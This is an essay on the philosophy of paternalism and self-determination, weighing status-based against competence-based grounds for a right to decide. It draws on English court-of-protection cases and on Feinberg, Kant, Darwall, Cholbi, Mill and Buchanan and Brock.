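# Status and Competence as Grounds for the Right of Self-Determination

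## What is the difference between having a right to decide and earning it?

The right of self-determination is the authority to make decisions about one's own life without being overruled by anyone else. A people has the same kind of authority over its common life. Most liberal societies take this right for granted, but philosophers disagree about where it comes from. Some ground it in status, holding that people have the right because they are persons, however well or badly they decide. Others ground it in competence, holding that people have the right because they can decide well, and only as long as they can. The disagreement rarely matters in ordinary life, since most adults run their own affairs well enough to have the right on either view. It matters when someone else could plainly decide better, which has usually meant a doctor or an official but could also mean an AI system that judges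 better than people on nearly every matter.

In February 2014 an English hospital trust asked the Court of Protection, which rules on whether adults are able to make their own decisions, to let it amputate a woman's leg. JB, as the court called her, was 62 and had diabetes, vascular disease and a long-standing diagnosis of paranoid schizophrenia. Her gangrenous right foot had already come off, leaving an open wound. The surgeons had changed their minds about where to cut, but they agreed that she needed an amputation, because the wound could become infected and kill her. JB had refused one the previous October. Since the new year she had refused on some days and agreed on others. The trust wanted the court to declare that she lacked the capacity to decide, that surgery was in her best interests, and that staff could sedate her if she resisted.

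In *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB*, the judge, Jackson (2014), accepted that any surgeon in the country would give JB the same advice, "but she does not have to take it". The trust had not proved that she lacked capacity, so the choice was hers, though by then she seemed willing to have the operation. In a graver case the next year, a woman refused further dialysis after a suicide attempt, although one of her doctors put the chance of her kidneys recovering at 85 to 95%. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, MacDonald (2015) thought the evidence about her capacity was finely balanced and disagreed with two psychiatrists. He accepted that people could call her choice unwise, but held that it bound the hospital.

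Jackson gave two reasons why refusals like these should bind even people who know better. He wrote that choosing for oneself is "a part of what it means to be a human being", which sounds like an appeal to status. He then gave the right to "anyone capable of making decisions", which sounds like an appeal to competence. He did not need to choose between the two reasons, because JB was a human being and, on his findings, capable of making the decision.

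### Ability and authority

Part of the trouble lies in the word "autonomy", which people use for the ability and for the authority alike. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg pulled the meanings apart. For Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, autonomy can mean any of four things:

- the capacity to govern oneself
- the actual condition of governing oneself, with the virtues that go with it
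- an ideal of character drawn from that condition
- the sovereign authority to govern oneself

He noted that capacity is "a matter of degree", whereas sovereign authority is absolute within a person's own moral boundaries. JB might understand her options better than one patient and worse than another, or better on some days than on others, but she cannot have a partial right to decide about her leg.

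Feinberg took the idea of sovereign authority from states. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes its sovereignty just as a squadron of fighter jets over the capital does, though the jets are far more serious. He also contrasted sovereignty with the home rule that a state may grant to one of its regions. The state can take back home rule when it likes, but its own sovereignty is not granted by anyone else. This is close to the difference between having a right to decide and earning it. A person who has authority only because they decide well is much like a region with home rule, and can lose that authority by deciding badly. Feinberg used the term "personal sovereignty" for a person's final authority within their own domain, which does not have to be earned in this way. Whether people have such authority needs a separate argument.

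The word "competence" has a similar double meaning, as den Hartogh (2015) points out in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* The abilities that go into a decision lie on a scale, but doctors and lawyers want a yes or a no. How much ability a patient has is a question of fact, while whether it is enough for her decision to stand is a question about what others may do to her. If it is enough, her decision counts whatever she decides, just as drivers must keep to whichever side of the road the government picks. This authority matters when her choice is a mistake, because she doesn't need authority to get others to go along with a choice they already think correct.

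A doctor can do exactly what a patient wants without respecting the patient's right to decide. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, imagines Bob, a stroke patient who needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands that the procedure has small risks and large benefits, but refuses it because he does not think it worth the risk. Suppose the doctor weighs Bob's refusal with every other consideration and finds that it just tips the balance. Bob gets his way, but the doctor would have overruled him if the tube had been slightly more useful. Groll calls a will that prevails in this way "substantially decisive". He argues that competent people can expect others to treat their will as "structurally decisive", which means that it settles the question without being weighed at all. On Groll's account, an incompetent patient's wishes still count, but as considerations to be weighed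 with the others.

### Hard and soft paternalism

If the doctor inserted the tube anyway, for Bob's sake, that would be paternalism. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines this as one party interfering with another's liberty or autonomy, without the other's consent, and only because they believe it will make the other better off or otherwise serve that person's interests or values. Arguing with Bob is not paternalism in this sense. MacDonald told the doctors in the dialysis case that they could keep offering the treatment and trying to persuade their patient to take it.

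Soft paternalism overrides only choices that are not voluntary enough, while hard paternalism overrides even informed and voluntary ones. The standard illustration comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. A man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge, and there is no way to warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him go if he does and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist would, at least sometimes, continue to hold him back.

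Feinberg's standard for whether a choice is "voluntary enough" is more flexible than the bridge suggests. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that coercion, factual mistakes, bad reasoning, haste and an emotional state that rules out clear thinking all make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg then requires a choice to be more voluntary the more severe and irreversible the threatened harm is, so a choice that could kill the chooser must be more voluntary than one that risks a minor, temporary harm.

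Whether the trust could lawfully operate on JB depended on which kind of paternalism it was proposing. If she had lacked capacity, operating on her under sedation would have been soft paternalism, and the court could have authorised it. Once Jackson found that she had capacity, the same operation against her will would have been hard paternalism and a criminal assault. JB probably would not have felt the difference. The man at the bridge will probably thank whoever stopped him, but den Hartogh observes that a patient with dementia will not thank carers who stop her cooking her own meals. He says the carers may be able to justify the interference, though they could not justify it to her.

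### Two jobs for competence

In Feinberg's account of personal sovereignty, a person alone decides what happens to their body, so long as they are "capable of deciding". Jackson's rule has much the same condition. Neither condition shows that being capable is the reason a person has the right.

Competence can be an entry condition for a right to decide that rests on something else, or it can be the reason someone has the right. An heiress may have to turn eighteen before she can control an estate, but the estate is hers because her aunt left it to her, and an older cousin does not have a better claim for being older. A pilot, by contrast, has the controls because of skill, so if a much better pilot is on board, the passengers have a reason to want that person to fly instead.

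If ability beyond the required level adds nothing to a person's claim to decide, competence is only an entry condition for that right and does not earn it. English law mostly fits this pattern. Jackson required only the broad understanding expected of the general population, and he put the burden of proof on the trust: "It is not for JB to understand everything, or to prove anything." The surgeon who gave evidence knew far more about legs than JB did, but this gave him no claim to decide about hers.

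Philosophers sometimes treat competence, or seem to treat it, as a way of earning the right to decide. Roberts (2017), in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference*, proposes that people should gain rights against interference "upon the demonstration of competence". They must show that they can acquire knowledge, fit means to ends, and form and revise a plan of life, and they must show more when the decision is riskier. In his example, Maude and Barry each ask a surgeon to remove a leg, and the surgeon delays both while the clinical team checks their competence. Once Maude passes, nobody may block her or delay her for further checks on that decision. Barry fails, so the doctors may permanently stop him from going ahead.

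This wording suggests that the right is earned, and Maude does have to pass a test. But competence may not be the underlying reason for her right. Roberts wants people to have these rights so that they can live by their own values, which is no reason to favour the cleverest. Once Maude has passed, a surgeon with much better judgment still gains no say over her leg.

Den Hartogh argues from the opposite side. If the right rests on people's interest in controlling their own lives, he sees no reason to require more than the ability to tell the options apart and pick one. Anyone who demands more, he argues, is already weighing another value, such as the person's welfare, against self-government. He presents this as a challenge that someone may yet meet. It is a serious challenge because it suggests that an entry condition is harder to separate from the ground of the right than the example of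 the heiress's birthday implies. A defender of the status-based ground has to explain why the right requires a particular level of ability without appealing to how well people's decisions turn out.

### Four positions

These distinctions leave four main positions. Each entry below ends with a first guess, still to be tested, about what would happen to the right to decide if a much better judge appeared.

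1. *Unconditional status.* Every person has the right, whatever their abilities. It would seem to stay exactly where it is, since nobody stops being a person when somebody wiser turns up.
2. *Status above a threshold.* People have the right as persons once they reach a minimum level of ability, and differences above that level change nothing. Feinberg's sovereignty, with its proviso, belongs here, and philosophers call this the threshold view. The right would seem to survive, provided that the arrival of the better judge does not push the minimum up.
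3. *A right justified by its good results.* People should decide for themselves because their lives go better that way. Feinberg finds this in Mill, who thought that an ordinary adult nearly always knows their own interests better than an official does, and that people develop their faculties by making choices. The right would seem to weaken as the better judge's record improved, unless choosing for oneself is itself a large part of the good result.
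4. *A right that goes to the better judge.* This is the comparative view. Den Hartogh considers a version of it on which others should recognise a patient's authority at the point where they have more reason to trust her assessment of her interests than their own. (He finds it too simple, since trust and self-respect matter as well.) The right would seem to pass straight to the newcomer.

The last two views are easy to confuse. Mill was defending a general policy, which can be justified even if outsiders know better in many cases, as long as they are wrong more often than not. On the comparative view, authority depends on a direct comparison of the two judges, so an outsider who knows better has the right to decide.

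How strong the right is is a separate question from where it comes from. Arneson rejects Feinberg's absolutism and points out that a real right can still be outweighed. A seat-belt law and a theocracy that dictates every serious choice in a person's life are both paternalistic, but they frustrate the person's interest in running their own life to very different degrees. When the intrusion is slight and the harm at stake is enormous, he calls it fanaticism to insist on the right. Someone could agree with him and still think the right comes from status. They would let the better judge step in occasionally without conceding that the judge had gained the right to decide.

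### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

Bob's refusal of the tube is a self-regarding decision because it mainly and directly affects only Bob. Feinberg followed Mill in using this test to set the limits of a person's domain, and he did not think indirect effects on others put a decision outside it. His example is a bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor every evening and gets up fresh for work. The man's colleagues may be sad for him and he may set a bad example, but the drinking is his own business. A policeman who is drunk on duty is acting outside his domain because other people depend on him.

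An argument for letting patients decide about their own treatment may not support a right to vote. JB decides only for herself when she decides about her leg, but when she votes on how much money hospitals should get, she helps to decide for every other patient in the country, and they have a stake in how well she judges. The right to share in government is a right to some power over other people, which "it's my life" does not justify. So a person could consistently think that status gives everyone the last word about their own body and that competence should settle who governs.

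Self-determination is more complicated for a people than for a single person. Feinberg modelled the sovereign person on the sovereign state, but noted that a state is made up of persons, who have rights of their own, unlike a person's organs and desires. Whenever a people decides something together, some of its members overrule others. A people's right to keep outsiders from ruling it therefore does not settle how its members should divide authority among themselves.

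## Why might people have a right to decide even when they decide badly?

Suppose that Bob, the stroke patient who refused a feeding tube, is making a mistake. He understands the risks and has thought about them, but by refusing he will lose years that he would have enjoyed. Nobody can defend his right to refuse by saying that he decides well. Feinberg would say that Bob's life belongs to Bob, roughly as Peru's territory belongs to Peru. Philosophers who follow Immanuel Kant are more likely to say that whoever overrules Bob fails to respect him as a person, even if it does him good. Critics suspect that both answers only restate in grander language the claim that nobody may overrule him.

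### The sovereign person

Feinberg argues for personal sovereignty by comparing people to nations. Apart from a few philosophical sceptics, nobody doubts that Peru has the exclusive right to govern its own territory, though there is no single obvious account of where such rights come from. He suggests that sovereignty simply comes with being a nation, a group of people with a good deal in common who have set up a system of law over the place where they live. A person is also a kind of union, of memories, loyalties, preferences and opinions, and most people are far more unified than nations. So if sovereignty belongs naturally to Peru, it should belong even more naturally to a person.

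Where the analogy with states fails, the difference favours the person. Other states may intervene to rescue people when a state sets out to exterminate part of its own population, but when a patient decides to have a kidney removed, there is no other person to rescue.

A sovereign also needs a territory, and the obvious candidate is the body. Feinberg thinks that sovereignty over one's body involves more than keeping other people off it. He imagines someone who wants to be sterilised and has found a willing doctor. If the state forbids the operation as wicked or imprudent, nobody has touched the patient, but the state has overruled their decision about their own body. The patient's consent is therefore both necessary and sufficient, so others may not operate without it or stop a willing surgeon from operating with it.

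The domain extends from the body to some "breathing space" around it, which shrinks to nothing on a busy street, and to a person's home and land. Its core consists of the decisions that shape a life, such as what work to do, whom to marry, which church to join and whether to have children. Feinberg admits that the boundaries are obscure and controversial, but he draws them roughly by Mill's test of whether a decision is self-regarding.

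Inside its boundaries, sovereignty is all or nothing. If wearing a seat belt falls within a driver's domain, a seat-belt law infringes the driver's sovereignty just as the lone fishing boat infringes a country's. Feinberg knows that many liberals would rather not oppose seat-belt laws, or rules that make hunters wear red. He advises them to draw the boundary more tightly, so that it protects only critical life decisions, rather than call the seat-belt law a minor invasion of sovereignty and weigh it against the lives it saves. Weighing it this way replaces sovereignty with a weaker right that a large enough benefit can outweigh.

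Unlike home rule, a sovereign right ends only if its holder gives it up. Feinberg imagines the Canadian parliament voting unanimously to join the United States, and other countries stopping it with threats. Those countries would protect Canada's future independence but violate its sovereignty. He accepts the same result for people. Adults have the right to close off their own future options if their choice is informed and voluntary, even, in the most extreme hypothetical case, by choosing to become slaves. Rescuers who drag an unwilling man from a police state into a liberal democracy make him freer but still violate his sovereignty.

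### When a person's right and a person's good conflict

A theory like this has to say what happens when people use their right to harm themselves. Feinberg sets out four ways of relating a person's right to a person's good:

1. *The right comes from the good.* People may decide for themselves only because, and only as far as, it is good for them to do so.
2. *The two always agree.* A foolish choice may do harm, but interfering with it always does more.
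3. *The right is basic.* It does not come from the person's good, and it wins when the two conflict.
4. *Neither has priority.* Both matter, and when they conflict people have to weigh them case by case.

Mill would have liked people's right to decide never to conflict with their own good, because he could then have opposed all paternalism and remained a utilitarian. He argued that people develop by making their own choices, so every interference harms them to some extent. Feinberg thinks Mill showed that interference always does some harm, but not that this harm always exceeds the harm prevented. Mill himself made an exception for the man who sells himself into slavery. He is therefore left, most of the time, with a right based on the person's good, and such a right no longer holds in the rare case where an outsider really knows better.

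Feinberg prefers to treat the right as basic. Only this one of the four views fits personal sovereignty, and he thinks it matches how people see themselves when somebody interferes, as when they say "my life to live as I please". He asks readers who find the result absurd to imagine being the person interfered with and to consider why that person chose badly.

Someone who chose an option because it was bad for them would be so irrational that the choice might not be voluntary. Someone who had a fact wrong would be glad to be corrected. But people who have different values, think a risk is worth taking, or are knowingly sacrificing their own good for a cause or another person would not be glad to have someone else's values imposed on them. Even people who later regret a choice may not wish that someone had forcibly prevented it.

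This account explains well why Bob would resent the tube, but it works less well for choices that people reliably regret. Arneson describes young adults who take up smoking because of how it looks, knowing that older smokers tend to wish they had never started. Many readers, imagining themselves at that age, would want somebody to stop them. Feinberg has to answer that the present self has authority over the future one, but that claim is part of the doctrine he is defending. He says he cannot prove the doctrine and hopes only that it will resonate with attitudes the reader already has.

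### Explanation or restatement?

Arneson asks whether personal sovereignty gives a reason to reject paternalism or whether rejecting paternalism is just one part of personal sovereignty. If it is just a part, sovereignty can't be a reason to accept it, because anyone who accepts sovereignty has already accepted that part. A doctor might ask why she may not insert the tube for Bob's sake. If the answer is that Bob has sole authority over himself, she could fairly complain that his authority is what she was asking about.

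A wider principle can still explain a narrower one if there is independent reason to believe it, and Arneson's own account shows how much wider sovereignty is. It binds private people as well as legislators, affects contracts and civil claims, and rules out laws against conduct that offends morality without harming anyone. Someone might already believe that the state may not ban sterilisation as wicked and that a stranger may not stroke their hair uninvited. Sovereignty accounts for both beliefs, though neither concerns paternalism, so it gives that person a real reason to leave Bob alone.

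The reply makes the doctrine depend on judgments about cases, and Arneson offers a case against it. Tom is miserable because someone else adopted the shelter rabbit he wanted, and he decides to kill himself. He is not mentally ill, nobody has deceived him, and he knows he would get over the rabbit. Feinberg's position gives Tom a right to go ahead, and Arneson infers that it would also forbid anyone to stop him by force, which he finds incredible. Arneson thinks people hold their lives as stewards, with a duty to the moral community not to waste them, so "it's my life" does not settle the matter.

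Tom's case is a stronger objection to the claim that the right is absolute than to the claim that it is basic. Even if the right does not come from his welfare, it could still be outweighed when he is about to throw away his life over a rabbit. Feinberg cannot give this answer, because he has ruled out weighing sovereignty against anything else.

Mistaken beliefs also pose a problem for Feinberg's analogy between persons and sovereign states. Arneson points out that a sovereign state is entitled to base its policies on delusions. If the Mexican government adopted a demonstrably false economic theory, the United States would still violate Mexico's sovereignty by sending in troops. Yet Feinberg protects a person's choice only if it is voluntary enough, and a serious factual mistake can mean that it isn't. In *Harm to Self* (1986) he explained that nonvoluntary choices are "the genuine choices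 of no one at all". Arneson calls this an exaggeration, since a reckless man who races his car along a foggy road may be acting in character. The idea that a choice has to be genuinely one's own does not come from the law of nations, so it needs an account of why a person's will matters. The Kantians begin with that question.

### Being one's own master

Kant held that every human being has one innate right, simply by being human. It is the right not to be constrained by anyone else's choice, so far as this is compatible with the same independence for everyone. Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* (2009) rebuilds Kant's theory of law and the state from this idea. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes the right as being able to decide your own purposes and be "your own master and slave to none". A slave with a wise and generous owner might live better than most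 free people, but he would still live by someone else's choices.

Grounding the right to decide in status rather than competence changes what a person must show to claim authority over anyone else. Ripstein asks how an institution staffed by ordinary, fallible people can be entitled to do things to others that none of them may do alone, and he looks for an answer consistent with everyone's independence of everyone else. Better judgment alone could not be that answer, because when a wiser person decides for someone, the choice is still somebody else's.

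The Kantian account also does not rely on Mill's harm principle, which holds that only harm to others justifies interference. In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, Ripstein argues that anyone committed to individual sovereignty has to give that principle up. According to *Sovereignty and Consent* (2023), critics object that it cannot explain what is wrong with harmless trespass. If a man lets himself into his neighbour's empty house, sits in her kitchen for an hour and leaves everything as he found it, he does her no harm, but he uses what is hers for his own purposes without asking. The same reasoning explains why operating on a patient who has refused can wrong her even if the operation makes her better.

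Valentini raises a version of the restatement problem in *Kant, Ripstein and the circle of freedom*. She argues that Ripstein means freedom to ground all rights, but that his notion of freedom already presupposes an account of those rights. In Ripstein's sense, a shopkeeper loses freedom if a rival takes her stock, but not if the rival attracts her customers. The difference seems to be that she owned only the stock. If so, people need to know who owns what before they can tell who is free.

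The circularity is most serious for property. A Kantian can say that bodies are different, since anyone who has purposes has to pursue them with their own body and mind. Whoever takes control of Bob's body takes control of the means he needs for any purpose, whatever the local property rules are. This argument is enough to support a right to refuse a feeding tube, though it may not be enough to support a whole theory of justice.

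A Kantian could think Bob is wrong to refuse treatment and still deny that anyone may override his refusal. Kant thought that the capacity to reason and set ends has a worth that no other benefit can match, and concluded that it is wrong to end one's life to escape pain. Arneson objects that this capacity has great but finite value, and that a dying person may have little of it left to protect. Even if Kant is right about what the patient ought to do, it doesn't follow that others may force treatment on him. The innate right allows force only against those who interfere with other people's freedom, and someone who refuses treatment interferes with nobody.

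### The standing to object

The philosopher Stephen Darwall bases the right on what people can demand of each other. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, imagines a middle-aged woman visiting her parents, who urge her to eat her broccoli. When she was small, they could properly consider only her welfare. Suppose they now take into account how much her independence matters to her, and conclude that she would still be better off with the broccoli and the nagging. Darwall thinks they would almost certainly be wrong, but that even if they were right, they would be failing to recognise her authority to demand, within limits, that they let her choose for herself.

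Someone who wants others to stop interfering in her decisions could answer them in two ways. She could argue that she would be happier if they left her alone, which gives them a reason to stop only if it is true. Or she could tell them to back off. Their reason to stop would then come from her standing to demand it, and if they ignored her, they would owe her an apology. Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* compares this demand with a sergeant's order to a private to do push-ups. According to a review of the book, the private's reason to obey is the sergeant's authority to give the order, whether or not the push-ups do any good.

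A right of this kind differs from a policy of promoting autonomy. Suppose a doctor could overrule Alan in front of a colleague and so shock the colleague out of overruling Carol. One patient would be overruled either way, so someone who only wanted to minimize interference would have no reason to prefer either option. On Darwall's account, Alan has a claim against the doctor, and the benefit to Carol does not cancel it.

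Darwall says that each of his four central ideas implies the other three: authority, demand, accountability and the special kind of reason that a demand creates. Arneson's question arises again here, because linked ideas can describe a right without showing that anybody has it. Darwall answers that people commit themselves to all four ideas whenever they make demands of each other. To demand something of a person, rather than simply push them, is to treat them as a free and rational agent who can respond to this kind of authority and who has it too. When the parents order their daughter to eat up, they must therefore rely on a standing that she shares.

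Darwall's argument has a gap. A surgeon who sedates a patient and operates demands nothing of her, so he does not commit himself to anything by operating. He probably makes demands of other people, and would be indignant if a colleague sedated him. To avoid inconsistency, he would have to say that his good judgment entitles him to make demands, and that the patient lacks this entitlement because her judgment is poor. Darwall can reply that adults do not ordinarily hold each other to account on this basis, but that does not prove that they could not.

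### The insult in taking over

Several philosophers think that what the parents in Darwall's example do is also insulting. Seana Shiffrin argued in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that paternalists go wrong by substituting their own judgment for someone else's on matters that are properly that person's business. Jonathan Quong argued in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011) that paternalism involves acting on a low opinion of another adult's reasoning, willpower or emotional control, which treats that adult as less than a free and equal citizen.

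These views also apply to cases that involve no force. Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, points out that people can be paternalistic by keeping quiet about something, or by bribing a friend to do what is good for him. He cites George Tsai's observation that even persuasion can be paternalistic, as when one person bombards another with good reasons while pressing for a quick decision, leaving them no room to think. The doctors in the dialysis case were free to keep trying to persuade their patient, but they could have done so disrespectfully.

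Cholbi then asks which part of a person's reasoning the paternalist takes over. His example is a recovered alcoholic who deceives her grown-up son to keep him from drinking. She could interfere with any of three powers:

- *Recognition*, the power to see that an option is worth considering. She eats with him only at restaurants that serve no alcohol, changes the channel when an advert for it comes on, and keeps him away from friends who drink, so that drinking never occurs to him.
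- *Discrimination*, the power to weigh options and choose among them. She lets him consider drinking but exaggerates the dangers.
- *Satisfaction*, the power to carry out what one has chosen. He has already decided not to drink, and she hides the fact that a hard-drinking friend has phoned to invite him out.

Cholbi thinks interfering with recognition is the worst of these and interfering with satisfaction the least bad. By keeping her son ignorant of alcohol, the mother controls what he can consider, and therefore also what he can choose and what he will try to do. When she hides the phone call, she leaves his decision in place and doubts only that he will stick to it. So she would need the prospect of a much larger benefit to justify keeping him ignorant than to justify hiding the call.

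The ranking compares ways of interfering with the same goal, and only by how paternalistic they are. Tying someone to a chair to keep them from a dessert may be worse overall than lying about how it tastes, though the lie interferes with a more important power. Unlike Feinberg, Cholbi thinks a large enough benefit can sometimes justify paternalism, though he thinks paternalism is always a strong reason against doing something.

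### Is there an insult if the judgment is true?

Suppose the doctor is right about Bob, and has the evidence to prove that he is poor at weighing risks and she is good at it. Believing what the evidence supports is not usually an insult. Someone who thinks a friend is hopeless with money need not think that the friend matters less than other people. Equal moral status doesn't require equal judgment, so the doctor can have a low opinion of Bob's judgment and still regard him as her moral equal. Cholbi acknowledges, in an objection he raises to his own theory, that respecting Bob would require a kind of make-believe if it meant pretending that he reasons well.

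Cholbi replies that we owe respect to a person's power of judgment, which includes the power to misjudge, and not to each use of it. A doctor who deferred to Bob only when he was right would be respecting correct answers, which she could have reached without him. She can respect Bob's power of judgment and still know that he is bad with risks, as long as she does not treat this as a reason to take the decision from him. Judges do something similar when they set aside evidence that the police obtained by coercion. Cholbi borrows this idea from Ian Carter, who calls it "opacity respect", which means declining to look further into how capable people are as moral agents once they have a certain minimum of ability.

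This seems right, but it weakens the insult theory, because the wrong now lies in the doctor's acting on her low opinion of Bob in a matter that was his to decide, rather than in the opinion itself. A driving instructor who grabs the wheel from a learner also acts on a low opinion, but insults nobody, because the learner never had the final say over the car. The doctor's act therefore insults Bob only because he already has authority over his treatment, so the insult cannot be what gives him that authority. Cholbi accepts much of this in a footnote, where he says that paternalism insults people because it intrudes on their agency, and not the other way round.

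The insult theory does explain why a well-meant intrusion can hurt so much. A public policy that singles out a group as needing supervision may also make their neighbours think less of them, even if every individual judgment behind it is accurate. The size of this harm depends on how contemptuous the neighbours are, so it could shrink or disappear in a kinder society, but Bob would still have his complaint against his doctor.

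### What the status rests on

Philosophers have different views about which feature of people might give them this authority. For Feinberg, it is being a person, a single self with its own memories and loyalties who can decide. For Kant, it is the capacity to set ends and choose the means to them. For Darwall, it is what he calls second-personal competence, the ability to make demands of others and to answer for oneself when they make demands in return. Cholbi points to the powers of recognition, discrimination and satisfaction, and Shiffrin to whatever powers people have just by being agents.

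None of these is the ability to choose well. Darwall's basis is perhaps the furthest from it, since a woman with a terrible diet can still be able to tell her parents to back off and to apologise when she has wronged them. But all of them are abilities that people have to different degrees. Feinberg quotes the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, for whom someone is a person to the extent that their interests form a coherent whole. Arneson describes rational agency as a bundle of abilities, each of which also varies by degree. If agency is the reason people are owed respect, why should people with more agency not be owed more respect?

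Feinberg might have hoped to avoid this by appealing to individuality. He complained that Kant based a person's dignity on abstract features that everyone shares, and wanted to base it at least partly on what is unique to each person. Arneson replies that the capacity to develop as an individual is itself something people share. He adds that if someone made perfect copies of him, he would no longer be unique but would be worth just as much.

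The usual answer is to set a minimum level of ability. Cholbi and Carter think that below this level a person no longer has a will to defer to, and that other people should instead protect or restore the person's agency. Darwall is uneasy about drawing such a neat line. He admits that young children, people with mental disabilities and animals also deserve respect, though they lack the full competence he describes. He suggests that adults can treat children as having a standing they do not yet have, because this helps the children acquire it.

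Arneson thinks that setting a minimum level of competence for the right also harms some people. Some choose badly through no fault of their own, and they lose the most when others leave them to it. He calls the ban on paternalism an ideology of "the good choosers", who never needed the protection that it takes away from everyone else. One possible reply is that paternalists would also overrule bad choosers most often, so bad choosers have more at stake on both sides. That gives them a strong interest in having the right, but it does not explain why they should have the same right as people much further above the minimum.

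## Why might the right to decide depend on the ability to decide well?

The best-known defence of people's freedom to run their own lives, Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), argues that people should be free because freedom makes their lives go better. Mill declined to rely on "the idea of abstract right, as a thing independent of utility". He thought freedom benefits people only if they have certain abilities, so he limited his principle to "human beings in the maturity of their faculties". This excluded children and, in the same passage, whole peoples whom he thought unready for liberty.

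### Knowing best and learning by choosing

One of Mill's arguments is that even the most ordinary man or woman knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, and cares far more about how their life turns out. Officials have to rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the particular case. He concluded that when the public interferes in somebody's private affairs, it will probably interfere wrongly.

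This reasoning depends on facts that could change. A woman with diabetes may feel well while a sensor on her arm shows that her blood sugar is dangerously low, and on that point the sensor is the better guide. Suppose people choose well for themselves in 80 cases out of 100, and officials would choose well for them in 60. A rule against interference then gives better results, even though the officials would sometimes have been right where the person was wrong. If officials or an AI adviser could choose well in 95 cases, the same reasoning would favour interference.

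Mill also argued that people exercise judgment and self-control only when they make choices, and that these powers, like muscles, grow only with use. This argument applies even when someone else would choose better, because overruling a person deprives them of practice however good the other person's judgment is.

But the argument from practice also has premises that may be false. It works only if people survive their bad choices and learn from them, and Bob can't learn from refusing his feeding tube if he dies. The argument also requires that losing an option deprives a person of a good deal of practice, but a driver who must wear a seat belt still has plenty of other things to decide. Children probably gain more than anyone from practice in choosing, yet Mill lets adults overrule them, so the value of practice can't be enough to give a person the final say.

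At times Mill seems to value choosing for its own sake. He asks what someone would be worth as a human being if others had steered them safely through life. No discovery about officials or sensors could refute that view. But Feinberg's reply still applies, since the loss of choice may be smaller than the harm that interference prevents. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, doubt that a general rule against interfering would solve the problem, because in too many cases someone is very clearly making a mistake, even allowing for the value of letting them make it.

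### A standard that rises with risk

Mill did not have to say exactly how mature a person's faculties must be, but doctors need to know whether to accept a patient's answer. In *Deciding for Others* (1990), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock held that people are competent to do particular things, so the test in a hospital is whether this patient can make this decision at this time. Jennifer Hawkins and Louis Charland explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* that a patient's capacity can vary with time and circumstances. A patient may be drowsy after a dose of medicine and clear-headed before the next one, or become confused only in unfamiliar surroundings.

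Stanford University's *Capacity and the competent patient*, a set of course notes on the book, describes competence for Buchanan and Brock as a threshold, so whether a patient is competent does not depend on how they compare with other people.

Most theorists require four abilities: to communicate a choice, to understand the facts, to appreciate that they apply to oneself, and to reason about the options. Hawkins and Charland describe an elderly woman whose surgeons want to amputate her gangrenous feet. She can repeat what they told her, but talks about what she will do once her feet have healed. She may understand the facts without appreciating that they apply to her.

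Buchanan and Brock then argue that the worse the harm expected from a choice, the more ability the patient needs to make it, and the more certain the assessor must be that the patient has that ability. Their reason is that an assessor can err either by letting a patient suffer from a choice the patient was not fit to make, or by overruling a patient who was fit to choose. Overruling a fit patient is the worse mistake when little is at stake, but deferring to an unfit one may be worse when the patient's life is at stake.

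The numbers in this example are made up and far more exact than any real assessment. Ruth has mild dementia and scores 60 out of 100 for her ability to decide about her treatment. Her hospital calculates expected harm by multiplying the chance of a bad outcome by its severity, with death counting as 100. The hospital requires a score of at least 40 plus half the expected harm.

| Ruth's decision | Expected harm | Score required | Result at 60 |
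|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a cream for a rash | 10% chance of a harm of 20 = 2 | 41 | Competent |
| Refusing to have an infected foot amputated | 70% chance of death = 70 | 75 | Not competent |
| Agreeing to the amputation | Certain loss of the foot (20) plus a 5% chance of death (5) = 25 | 52.5 | Competent |

Ruth may refuse the cream but not the amputation, though her score is the same in both cases. She may consent to the amputation even though she is not competent to refuse it, a result Buchanan and Brock accept. Her competence also depends on the surgeon's forecast. If he thought the infection had only a 30% chance of killing her, the required score would fall to 55 and she would be competent to refuse.

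*Difficult Capacity Cases* (2022), an interview study of hospital psychiatrists, describes a similar case involving a real patient. She had anorexia nervosa and trouble swallowing, and an assessor found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then explained that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist later found that she had capacity.

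### Risk by the patient's own lights

Roberts, whose test Maude passed and Barry failed, accepts the rising standard but measures the risk differently. He also wants bioethicists to base patients' rights on competence instead of autonomy. Philosophers have defined autonomy in many incompatible ways, and some definitions require a person's preferences to fit together, or their values to be authentically their own. Many people who ought to control their own treatment would fail such tests. Patients demonstrate competence, in Roberts's sense, by acquiring knowledge, choosing means that suit their ends, and forming and revising a life plan. Acquiring knowledge takes perception, memory and the ability to check one's beliefs against the world. The life plan supplies the patient's ends, ranks them, and determines how much risk to one end she will accept for the sake of another.

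Roberts measures the riskiness of a decision by how badly it could damage the person's life plan. He imagines a magician who asks a surgeon to amputate one of his own hands. The magician does card tricks, still hopes to perform full time, and hates accepting help. Losing a hand would prevent most of what he wants, so the clinical team sets a high standard of competence, which he fails. Sandra has wanted to lose a leg for a long time. She has tried living with crutches and a wheelchair and accepts the inconvenience. The team sets her a lower standard, which the magician could have met, and she has her operation.

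On this approach Ruth might be able to refuse the amputation after all. Suppose she fears death much less than most people, so that by her own values it counts as 30 instead of 100. The expected harm of refusing then falls to 21 and the required score to 50.5, which she passes.

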